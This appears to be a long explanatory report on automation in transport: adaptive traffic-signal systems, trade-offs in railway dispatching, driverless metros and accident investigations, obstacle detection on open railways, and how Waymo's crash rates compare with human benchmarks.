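More than 250 towns and cities use SCOOT, a traffic-light control system developed by Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, according to Roads & Bridges' *Seattle deploys adaptive traffic-control system along congested corridor*. SCOOT detects cars approaching a junction, predicts the queue they will form, and adjusts the light timings in small steps. SCATS, from Sydney, has its detectors at the stop line and measures how fully cars used the last green light. Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in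 Pittsburgh, groups approaching vehicles into clusters, works out the best order to let them through, and sends the next junction a forecast of the traffic heading there. All three rely mainly on measurement, prediction and search, and could work without machine learning.

Researchers have also trained traffic signal controllers by reinforcement learning. *GuideLight* (2024) reports that its controller clearly beats SCATS and fixed timings on the share of green time that vehicles use, which is one of the things the controller was rewarded for in training.

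### Turning the system off

Cities usually judge adaptive signals by comparing traffic before and after installation. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* describes a more careful test in Mesa, Arizona. The city switched off an adaptive system it had used for over a year and ran ordinary coordinated timings for about 30 days. GPS devices in cars recorded journeys with the adaptive system on and off. Average travel times showed no clear difference between the two.

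Adaptive signals may still help when traffic is unusual, such as after a crash or a football match, even if the average doesn't show it. But the Mesa case is a reason to be cautious about before-and-after studies. The Federal Highway Administration cites an estimate that signal timings perform about 3% worse each year as traffic patterns change. A city that replaces a five-year-old plan could therefore see an improvement of around 15% just because the old plan was out of date, and engineers could have achieved much of that by retiming the existing lights.

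Switching a system on and off avoids this problem, but the agency notes that such tests are harder to support politically. A city that has just paid for new signals has little reason to run a test that might show they make no difference.

There is even less evidence on pedestrians. Detectors and phones record cars automatically, but staff typically measure pedestrians' delay with a stopwatch, from when someone arrives at the kerb until they step into the road. The Federal Highway Administration says such methods work but cost too much to use for long periods.

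### Mercer Street

Signals that respond mainly to cars can make crossing harder for pedestrians, as Seattle found in 2017. The city installed SCOOT at 32 junctions on and around Mercer Street, a congested road to the freeway. Eastbound drivers saved 18 seconds in the morning and 2.7 minutes in the evening, but westbound journeys got slower, according to city figures cited by The Urbanist. Pedestrians sometimes waited more than three minutes to cross. Most crossings gave them 15 to 25 seconds to do so, down from nearly a minute, according to MyNorthwest's *Mercer Mess traffic improvement creates issues for pedestrians*.

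The software was working as intended. The Seattle Department of Transportation told residents in *Adapting to Mercer Street* (2017) that SCOOT was designed to improve traffic flow, and that showing a walk signal in every cycle, even when no one was waiting, would be inefficient.

After complaints, engineers gave pedestrians more time at six junctions. Seattle Department of Transportation (2017) reported in July that this did not lengthen travel times along Mercer over the next two weeks. The engineers also cut 12 seconds from the signal cycle in the nearby Uptown area, so everyone there waited less for their turn. The test was short, but it suggests that the first settings had made pedestrians wait with little or no benefit to drivers.

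In 2021 Seattle adopted a policy on signal timing for pedestrians. By then, walk signals appeared without anyone pressing a button at nearly 480 junctions, according to the Seattle Department of Transportation (2021). The city had decided to give walking more weight, and engineers reprogrammed the lights to do so.

### Google's suggestions

Google's Project Green Light suggests changes to traffic light timings, and city engineers decide whether to make them. It uses anonymous movement data from phones to work out where cars stop and how the lights are timed. The suggested changes are small, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another or starting a green light slightly later than the one at the next junction. An engineer reviews each suggestion and enters the accepted ones by hand. A few weeks later, Google reports whether traffic improved.

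Google (2025) says the system could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%, but these figures describe the best cases. Boston's former chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, says in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that delay fell by 13% on average at the junctions the city modified. Boston has tried the system's suggestions at more than a quarter of its 900 signals. Engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations because the changes did not help or made things worse.

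It isn't clear whether the 13% includes those locations. If it covers only the changes that Boston kept, and the others achieved nothing, the average gain from following a suggestion was nearer 9%. The city doesn't appear to have compared the junctions with similar ones it left alone. Some of the gains came from finding broken detectors and wrongly configured lights, which is useful but closer to maintenance than to better timing.

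Henry Liu of the University of Michigan has run a similar project in Birmingham, Michigan. His system cut time at junctions by as much as 20% and stops by as much as 30%, but the town's traffic lights had previously run on old fixed timings. "It's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to", he told Scientific American.

Human review catches two kinds of problem in Boston. The software sometimes gets a complicated junction wrong, which better data could fix. It also suggests changes that would work as intended but that the city doesn't want. Near a train station, for example, a longer cycle might help cars but delay pedestrians, who are the street's main users. Google's software was designed to reduce stops for cars, but engineers in Manchester, England, had deliberately timed some lights to help buses or to keep drivers out of residential streets, so they often ignored its recommendations.

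### Whose delay counts

A longer signal cycle usually lets more cars through, because the junction loses less time to changing lights. If each full cycle loses 10 seconds, a 60-second cycle leaves 83% of the time for moving traffic, and a 120-second cycle leaves 92%. But pedestrians then wait longer. If the walk signal lasts *g* seconds in a cycle of *C* seconds, someone who arrives at a random moment waits on average

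$$\frac{(C-g)^2}{2C}$$

With a ten-second walk signal, that is 21 seconds in the short cycle and 50 in the long one. Traffic data cannot determine how many seconds of a driver's time are worth one second of a pedestrian's, so somebody has to decide that before an optimiser can find the best cycle.

Sometimes a technical setting hides the decision. *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (2025) found in simulation that vehicles did better when the shortest permitted green fell from six seconds to four, but warned that pedestrians and cyclists might be affected differently. At a normal walking pace, a person covers about five metres in four seconds. Boston guarantees pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross 45 feet (about 14 metres), however many cars are waiting. Franklin-Hodge argues that such trade-offs are "not simply optimization problems"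 that smarter AI could solve, and that cities should not leave them to software.

Railways face the same choice, and not only between trains with different numbers of passengers. The Milan software had to balance punctuality against regular gaps between trains, and these can conflict. Suppose metro trains are due at 8:00, 8:05, 8:10 and 8:15, and the second runs four minutes late. If the others leave on time, the gaps are nine minutes, one minute and five. If the operator holds the third train until 8:12, the gaps are nine, three and three. Total train delay rises from four minutes to six, but passengers who arrive at random times wait 16 seconds less on average. Passengers already on the held train lose two minutes. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the metro promises a timetable or a frequent service.

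Train companies that compete on the same tracks may not want to reveal what a delay costs them, because rivals could learn how many passengers they carry. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* points out that without those figures, a central dispatcher has little choice but to minimise minutes of delay, as if every train mattered equally. The paper's system lets each train use its company's private costs when it proposes a plan. This keeps the figures private, but someone still has to decide how much weight a company may give to its own trains.

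Efficiency can also conflict with fairness. In the Flatland tests by Ließner and colleagues, efficiency fell steadily as protection against leaving any one train waiting grew stronger.

Existing rules can matter as much as the algorithm. Italian and Latvian railways forbid some ways of resolving conflicts between trains. Lamorgese and colleagues recalculated a week of traffic on an Italian line with and without these restrictions. With them, 7% of trains reached their destination more than 15 minutes late, compared with 1% without them. The calculation doesn't show whether the rules had a good purpose, such as protecting important trains. Software can calculate how much delay the rules cause, but the railway has to decide whether to keep them.

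## Driverless trains: what metros prove and what open railways require

Machines have driven trains on some metros since 1981, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a count by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). But these lines run mostly on fixed rules, so we can learn little from their record about the machine learning that an open railway would probably need.

### How a driverless metro runs

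Automatic train operation (ATO) is the equipment that starts a train, controls its speed and stops it at the platform. It works within limits set by train protection. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes a typical arrangement in which one system keeps trains apart, a second manages routes and the timetable, and ATO drives the trains.

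On a modern line, each train continuously reports its position by radio. A computer beside the track works out how far every train may go, which is usually to a point just short of the train ahead. Suppose the rear of that train is 400 metres away. The computer subtracts 40 metres for measurement error and a safety margin, which leaves a stopping limit 360 metres ahead. If the brakes can slow the train by at least 0.8 metres per second squared, its speed can be at most

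$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 0.8 \times 360} = 24 \text{ m/s}$$

or 86 km/h. If the train ahead doesn't move, the permitted speed falls to 46 km/h when the limit is 100 metres away, and to zero at the limit itself. If the radio link fails, the limit stays where it was and the train stops before reaching it.

Older lines divide the track into blocks and detect which ones contain a train. In Washington, the blocks were 12 to 477 metres long. A marker about 820 metres before the middle of the platform started the train's stopping programme, and further markers corrected the distance as the train slowed.

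The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) describes the checks that equipment on a driverless line in Yokohama makes before a train leaves a terminal. A unit in the station confirms that the train is standing in the right place and has a clear route, then sends it the direction of travel. The unit sends the command to depart only when the train doors and the platform doors are closed. Staff in a control room use screens to watch the platforms and the position of every train.

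Platform doors remove many of the hazards a driver would otherwise have to watch for. Lines without them can use track sensors. A report for the Danish Ministry of Transport on converting the S-bane, Copenhagen's suburban railway, to driverless operation describes a system that detects objects on the track and stops a train if necessary. According to the report, platforms with such a system are expected to be at least as safe as they are with drivers.

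Computers also drive more consistently than people. Railway Gazette explains that people often brake for a platform earlier than they need to, guided by landmarks such as a pillar or a signal. A train that brakes from 72 km/h at 1 metre per second squared takes 20 seconds to stop, and one that brakes at 0.8 takes 25. Over 20 stations, that adds 100 seconds of braking.

None of these steps requires software that learned from data, because each checks a simple condition, such as whether a door is closed or a block is clear. Metros that use AI mostly use it for tasks other than driving. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a metro operator's own view, recommends it for supervising the line. Transport Strategy Centre's *TSC Cross-Group Benchmarking Newsletter* (2026), from a group at Imperial College London that compares over 100 transport operators, finds that many are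 still running pilots or early versions. Some use video analysis to monitor platform edges and raise an alert when someone gets onto the track, but many metros have good cameras and little advanced AI to use with them, because of regulation, procurement or their own organisation.

### How common driverless metros are, and how they perform

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one metro line at GoA 4, the grade with no staff on board, up from 13 in 2000. According to UITP, these lines totalled 2,279 km and made up 14% of the world's metro lines and 11% of total metro length. Their length had grown by 75% in three years, mostly in Asia. Riyadh has since opened six driverless lines totalling 176 km, the longest such network in the world according to Gulf News' *List*.

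The totals depend on what counts as a metro. UITP's brief includes monorails and some light rail. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports that another UITP study, with the consultancy Roland Berger, found only 1,686 km for the same year. That study listed around 50 projects with another 1,751 km, enough to double the total by 2030.

The financial case for these lines is better documented than the safety case. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* compared costs and service using questionnaires and interviews with metro operators. Data from 23 lines suggested that running trains without staff on board could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. Lines built for unattended operation cost more, but two metros estimated a return on investment of 10% to 15%. Automated lines could run up to 42 trains an hour. Limited data also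 suggested that they were more reliable, though the study recommended a proper statistical analysis once more data was available.

Accident rates are harder to compare because automated lines tend to be newer and more of them have platform doors. Suppose a line with drivers has ten serious accidents a year, eight of which involve people who fall or step off the platform. The city installs platform doors, which prevent seven of those eight, and automates the driving at the same time. Accidents fall by 70%, entirely because of the doors. A fair comparison would need lines that have both drivers and platform doors.

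Official investigations are more informative about what goes wrong. Three accidents on automated lines had quite different causes, and none involved machine learning.

### Washington, 2009: a train that disappeared

On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The moving train was running automatically while its operator watched from the cab, so the line was not driverless.

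Metrorail's equipment located trains by sending an electrical signal through the rails from one end of a block to the other. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal. When the receiver gets no signal, it marks the block as occupied. At Fort Totten, the transmitter had begun to produce a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment rack without passing through the rails, so the block appeared clear even with a train on it.

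The fault had existed for five days, since technicians replaced a part and raised the transmitter's power. The system lost track of nearly every train in this block, but trains normally had enough speed to reach the next block, where the system detected them again. On the day of the accident, a train entered the block at only about 40 km/h because of congestion. Once the system lost track of it, it received no more speed commands. Trains were designed to stop when this happened, and this one stopped entirely inside the faulty block. The equipment then sent the next train a command to accelerate to 55 mph (89 km/h). A curve and a fence hid the stopped train from the second train's operator, who hit the emergency brake too late.

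Train protection failed, and poor maintenance allowed the fault to persist. After two near-collisions in 2005, the transit authority had devised a test that would have revealed the fault, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The control room was also receiving about 8,000 track alarms a week, and those from the faulty block cleared automatically.

Metrorail switched to manual driving after the accident, but this could not remove the fault, because the same equipment set the maximum speed for trains driven by hand. The NTSB addressed the fault more directly by recommending software that continuously checks the position data and raises an alert when a train vanishes from it. The protection system could not do this because it calculated speeds only from which blocks were occupied at that moment, not from where trains had just been.

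### Yokohama, 2019: a train that went backwards

At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a driverless train with 25 passengers left Shin-Sugita station in Yokohama in the wrong direction. Eight seconds later it hit the buffer at the end of the track at about 25 km/h. The buffer was designed for impacts at up to 10 km/h, so the train hit it with more than six times the energy it could handle. Seventeen passengers were injured, twelve of them seriously.

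One cable carried the signal for the motors to run towards the other end of the line, and a second carried the signal to run back towards Shin-Sugita. The first broke on an earlier trip that evening after rubbing against a steel part. Nobody noticed, because the motor controllers kept the last direction they had received and the train finished its journey normally. It then returned to Shin-Sugita using the second cable. When the station unit signalled the train to set off again, the direction signal could not reach the motors through the broken cable, so they kept the direction of the previous trip.

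The station unit had requested and received confirmation of the direction, but the confirmation came from a different cable, the one that selected which end of the train was the front. That cable worked, so the system reported no fault. No other function checked whether the train was moving the right way, and the motors were still driving it when it struck the buffer.

The automation in this case was badly designed. The Japan Transport Safety Board also blames the train's manufacture, because workers had not protected the cables properly and nobody inspected the wiring afterwards. It found that both errors arose because the operator, the vehicle manufacturer and the equipment manufacturer had not agreed clearly on how the parts should work together and had not checked the design well enough for dangerous failures. A driver in the front cab would probably have noticed within a second or two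 that the train was going backwards. A simple automatic check comparing the ordered direction with the movement of the wheels could also have detected this.

### Kuala Lumpur, 2021: a train that a person drove

Two trains collided in a tunnel on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line on 24 May 2021. Mohsen (2021) reports the findings as the transport minister presented them in *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes*. At 6.26 pm, one of train 40's two onboard computers failed. Staff emptied the train and sent it towards the depot under the second computer's control. At 8.13 pm that computer failed too, and the train stopped safely between two stations.

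The control centre could no longer move train 40, so it sent a member of staff to drive the train by hand to the next station and restart its automatic system. The driver went the wrong way. Meanwhile, controllers were holding train 81, with 213 passengers, at the station behind. They let train 81 leave without confirming that train 40 was back under automatic control. The two trains collided, and 64 people were taken to hospital, six of them to intensive care.

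Here the equipment failed first, but manual driving and control-room procedure caused the crash. The driver should have reported the track section numbers along the way, and the controllers should have asked for them. This would have made it clear that the train was going the wrong way. Poor conditions in the tunnel may have made the numbers hard to read. The committee found nothing wrong with maintenance, according to Selangor Journal. That finding deserves some caution because a senior transport ministry official led the committee and the operator is state-owned.

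The accident at Urda in Spain in 2026 also happened after protection equipment had failed and people had taken over. A driverless metro therefore needs a safe procedure for driving a train manually, and staff who practise it even if they rarely use it. Trains that always have drivers can also lose their protection equipment, so ending automation would not solve this problem.

### Why open railways are harder

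Metro engineers can treat anyone on the track as an emergency, but on an open railway people have good reasons to be close to trains. They wait on platforms without doors, walk along paths beside the line, drive over level crossings and work on the track a few metres from passing trains. Animals also get through fences, and the right response depends on whether the animal is big enough to derail a train, like a cow, or too small, like a fox.

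A train that braked for everyone it detected near the track would stop at every busy platform, so detecting people is only part of the job. Müller (2025) points out in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* that train drivers also consider where a person is, how they are moving and whether they seem to have noticed the train.

The other difficulty is distance. If a train runs at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to detect a danger and apply the brakes, and then slows at a rate *a*, it stops after

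$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 160 km/h, a two-second delay adds 89 metres to the 1.4 km braking distance calculated earlier, for a total of 1.5 km. The table uses the same delay and braking rate to show what happens if a train detects an obstacle at 600 metres, the range that safe.trAIn failed to reach, or at 240 metres, where German drivers typically noticed a person by day.

| Speed of train | Stopping distance | Speed at the obstacle if detected at 600 m | Speed at the obstacle if detected at 240 m |
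|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 110 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 80 km/h | 397 m | Stops in time | 53 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 860 m | 69 km/h | 106 km/h |
| 160 km/h | 1,500 m | 128 km/h | 151 km/h |

Better brakes would shorten the stopping distance, but not enough. A train braking at 1.2 metres per second squared from 160 km/h would need about 910 metres to stop. On a curve or near a tunnel, the view ahead may be much shorter than any sensor's range.

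Drivers can't stop in time at these speeds either. Railways rely on fences, barriers and the public to keep the track clear, and this protection works equally well with or without a driver. But a driverless train still needs to detect what is ahead. A driver who notices someone at 600 metres can sound the horn, and at 160 km/h the person then has 13 seconds to get out of the way. Detection at 240 metres leaves about five seconds. After a collision, somebody also has to warn other trains and find out whether anyone is hurt. A railway that removes the driver needs another way to do all of this.

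### Sensors beside the track

Placing a sensor at the hazard itself avoids the problem of range. A railway can install radar at a level crossing and link it to the interlocking, so that no train gets a green signal until the crossing is clear. At 160 km/h, the train needs to know whether the crossing is clear at least 34 seconds before it arrives. If a car breaks down on the crossing when the train is 20 seconds away, no sensor can prevent a collision, but an early warning can still reduce the speed of the impact.

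China's high-speed lines use this approach on a large scale. 安 reports 56,000 cameras and nearly 310,000 valid alarms up to April 2026, or between five and six alarms per camera. Fixed cameras have an easier task than cameras on a train because the background hardly changes, so software can learn what an empty track looks like at each location. They can also raise the alarm while the train is still many kilometres away.

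False alarms limit what a railway can do with such a system. If each of the 56,000 cameras gave one false alarm a month, staff would have nearly 1,900 a day to check. They could probably manage that across a whole country, but if every alarm stopped a train automatically, the network would be constantly disrupted. Without a count of false alarms, outsiders can't judge whether the Chinese system could take over from drivers.

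Covering a whole rural line with cameras would be expensive for the few trains that use it. The trains would need to carry detectors instead, and someone has to decide whether those detectors are good enough.

### How people judge a missed person

People who audit a detector may judge something other than what they were asked to. Müller, a psychologist in Dresden, tested this in three experiments with image sequences of people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Müller actually placed the highlights by hand to control exactly what the supposed AI got wrong.

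In the first experiment, 33 participants judged 48 sequences of ten images each. They rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100, and explained their ratings in writing. They learned from an instruction video that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger.

| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Detected everyone | 95.0 |
| Missed someone who was hard to see | 66.2 |
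| Missed someone in plain sight | 53.9 |
| Missed a hard-to-see person on the track, less than 40 m away | 36.3 |
| Missed a hard-to-see person on the track, more than 80 m away | 62.3 |
| Missed a hard-to-see person off the track, more than 80 m away | 81.9 |

The missed person's position affected ratings most, although participants knew that the AI did not take it into account. They gave danger as a reason in only about 7% of their explanations. The average rating was 68.9 when the AI missed someone for two of the ten images, but missing them for three was rated about as harshly as missing them for all ten.

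The ratings also depended on how participants were asked. Obvious misses averaged 69.0 when participants rated each image separately and 53.9 when they rated the sequence as a whole. An assessor with a pass mark of 60 would accept the system under one method and reject it under the other.

The participants were right to treat missing someone on the track as worse than missing someone on a platform, but their leniency about distant people is a problem. Under the braking assumptions used above, a train can stop within 40 metres only at 22 km/h or less, and within 80 metres only at 33 km/h or less. At normal speeds, a train needs to detect a person more than 80 metres away to have a chance to slow down. Auditors who forgive distant misses could approve a detector that finds people reliably only when it is too late to stop.

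The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and were not safety assessors, who might judge differently. The near and distant cases also differed in more than distance, since people close to the train were hard to see because of an unusual posture or an obstruction, while distant people looked small. Even so, the results favour setting the measure in advance, for example the share of people on the track that the system detects while the train can still stop in time. Müller recommends that safety audits consider such mismatches between what an AI can do and what people expect of it.

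### Trials outside the metro

Rio Tinto, a mining company, has run driverless iron-ore trains through the Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2018, with staff monitoring them from Perth, about 1,500 km away. This shows that long, heavy trains can run without drivers outside tunnels. But the lines cross remote country, the company runs both the trains and the track, and nobody is on board, so a commuter line with a school beside it is a different operational design domain. Heavy trains also need a long distance to stop. A loaded ore train that slows at 0.2 metres per second squared needs more than 1.2 km to stop from 80 km/h, so its safety depends far more on keeping the track clear than on detecting obstacles.

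Passenger railways have been more cautious. In the Czech Republic, the signalling company AŽD has tested a railcar at GoA 3, with an attendant on board, on a rural branch line. JR East was developing automatic operation for Tokyo's busy Yamanote Line in 2019 and also planned to keep staff on driverless trains to deal with emergencies, according to its *Sustainability Report 2019* (2019). Staff on board can help passengers and inspect a stopped train, but they aren't watching the track, so they can't make up for a detector that misses a person. GoA 3 therefore needs detection as good as GoA 4 does.

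GoA 2 avoids that requirement because the driver still watches the line. Its main attraction is more precise running. A Europe's Rail poster describes software, built by ProRail and Delft University of Technology, that turns a traffic plan into time windows for each train. The software allows for several ways of driving, such as going as fast as possible or saving energy, and checks whether two trains could need the same stretch of track at once. If they could, it narrows the windows so that one train slows down early instead of braking at a red signal and starting again. If that doesn't work, it sends the problem back to the traffic management system for a new plan.

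The Dutch team tested this approach in a simulator with real onboard components. The approach needs no camera or machine learning, and the driver can still brake for a person on the track. Railways can therefore gain much of the punctuality and energy saving of automatic driving before anyone has solved obstacle detection, though they will still have to pay drivers.

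## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Robotaxis already use software to recognise a person in the way and brake in time on city streets, a task that operators of open railways don't yet trust software to do. Waymo's cars have driven far enough to be compared with human drivers, and they crash much less often than the average driver on similar streets. It is still uncertain whether they also kill fewer people. No other operator publishes enough data to show whether its cars crash less than human drivers.

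### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those average drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
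| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates imply that human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over this distance, while Waymo's cars had about 182. For serious injuries and deaths, the numbers are about 58 and 3. Chance can easily change a count as small as three. By the usual statistical method for rare events, the true reduction in serious injuries and deaths could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

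Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and grades each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact.

The largest drop in the number of injury crashes is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 against an expected 404. They had 7 with pedestrians against an expected 93. The smallest percentage reduction is in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. A robotaxi has less control over whether it is hit from behind than over whether it hits the car in front.

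### How to build a human benchmark

The percentages depend as much on the human crash rate as on Waymo's. Analysts have to choose which places, roads, crashes and drivers to include in the human rate.

A fair comparison must account for where the cars drive, because crash rates vary within a city. Suppose people have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. They average 1.75 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown should be compared with a human rate of 3.4, almost twice as high. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment by taking police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

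The next problem is that people don't report every crash. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. If police record 100, the true number is therefore about

$$\frac{100}{1 - 0.32} = 147$$

Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes accordingly. Without this correction, its reported reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

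Analysts also have to count crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' miles, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed human-driven vehicles per mile. Using the number of crashes per mile instead makes robotaxis look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers.

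The most debatable part of the comparison is the choice of human driver. Waymo uses the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes robotaxis prevent today, but it doesn't show whether they drive better than a careful person.

For some of its research, Waymo uses a stricter standard, a sober driver who is looking at the danger. The company can simulate how such a driver would respond in a particular crash, as it did for the Santa Monica accident, but it can't calculate a crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. If these drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be 64%. They would need 82% fewer than average to match Waymo's cars.

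The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

### The Insurance Institute's check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the main check from outside the company. This study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, covers July 2021 to December 2024.

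During that period, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contact, which few human drivers would report. To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from the robotaxi data. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents from all companies and excluded about a quarter, which happened on private property, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. For the remaining 736, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo without a driver.

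Those Waymos had driven 49.96 million miles, which gives

$$\frac{64}{49.96} = 1.28 \text{ crashes per million miles}$$

Human drivers in the same urban areas had a crash rate of 4.06. At that rate, they would have had about 203 crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

A count of random events typically varies by about its own square root. The square root of 64 is 8, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 48 to 80 crashes. This is 24% to 39% of the number for human drivers, a reduction of between 61% and 76%. Teoh and colleagues' more careful calculation gives 60% to 75%.

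The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in judging which crashes people would report. Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate if the researchers had counted only the 25 crashes they felt sure about, and 83% higher if they had counted all 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos on public roads. The second comparison is unfair because people seldom call the police about a scraped bumper, but critics and supporters can draw opposite conclusions from the same federal data depending on which incidents they count.

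Some evidence suggests that the researchers sorted the crashes sensibly. The files mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no".

### Why the two sources disagree about San Francisco

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark in San Francisco, its best result in any city. Teoh and colleagues find that Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is the smallest clear one in any city, with 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. For injury crashes alone, however, their figures show a reduction of about 76%.

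Most of the disagreement comes from the estimates of how often human drivers crash. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's concentrates on the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark should therefore match its cars' driving conditions more closely, but it makes the result depend heavily on the company's adjustment.

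Comparing Waymo's own injury rates with the lower IIHS benchmarks is a harsh test, because only Waymo's rates include minor injuries that people might never report. Even so, Waymo's rates are 47% to 63% lower in the four cities that both sources cover. These numbers are rough because the periods differ, but they suggest that the choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage without eliminating it.

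### Austin, night driving and empty seats

Austin was the only city where Teoh and colleagues found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, by 3%. Waymo had driven 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, its true rate could have been from about 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

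In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published how many miles either group drove at night. If both did the same share of their driving at night, Waymo's crash rate would have been about 74% lower than the human rate in daylight but only 52% lower in the dark. If robotaxis did a larger share of their driving at night, as taxis may, their night-time advantage would be greater than 52%.

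Road types differ too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes several sceptics, including Henry Liu, the engineer behind the traffic-light project in Birmingham, Michigan, who considers it unfair to compare Waymo's mostly slow city miles with human driving in general. Both Waymo and Teoh and colleagues remove freeways from the human figures, which partly answers the objection. But this also means neither result applies to freeways, where California ordered Waymo to stop driving in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

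Robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury when they crash. About half the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect using federal data on several companies. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

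Empty seats reduce injuries, which is a real benefit, but they don't make the software a better driver. However, they can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. It also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, who can be hurt even when the car is empty.

### Old software and company mileage

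Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates.

Much of Waymo's record is recent. It had driven 127 million miles by September 2025 and drove more than half of its total in the following nine months. At the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, it also reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that advantage had halved over the next 101 million miles, the overall figure would have dropped to about 67%. It stayed at 82%, which suggests that the newer versions were about as safe on average. However, an average over this many miles can't reveal a fault that the company introduced very recently.

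Another weakness is that Waymo supplies the mileage. No national rule requires companies to publish it, and the IIHS study had to rely on Waymo's figures. Liu told Zipper that he had not seen an "unbiased, transparent analysis" and did not have the raw data. Waymo disputes this and publishes its mileage by area and a list of its crashes. The IIHS study appeared six months later and answers part of Liu's complaint, since its researchers classified the crashes themselves. Waymo's cars would have to have driven fewer than 16 million miles, instead of 50 million, for their crash rate in that study to equal the human one. An error or exaggeration that large seems unlikely.

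### Who hits whom

For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, reporters at the newsletter Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, someone hit it from another direction. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the other four, including the Santa Monica crash, the blame was mixed or unclear.

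These accounts come from Waymo's own crash reports, and Jang's findings give reason to read such reports carefully. Jang had a language model classify crashes from companies' descriptions. In 26 cases, data on which parts of the vehicles were damaged indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the text. Jang concludes that the model's classifications reflected the companies' framing.

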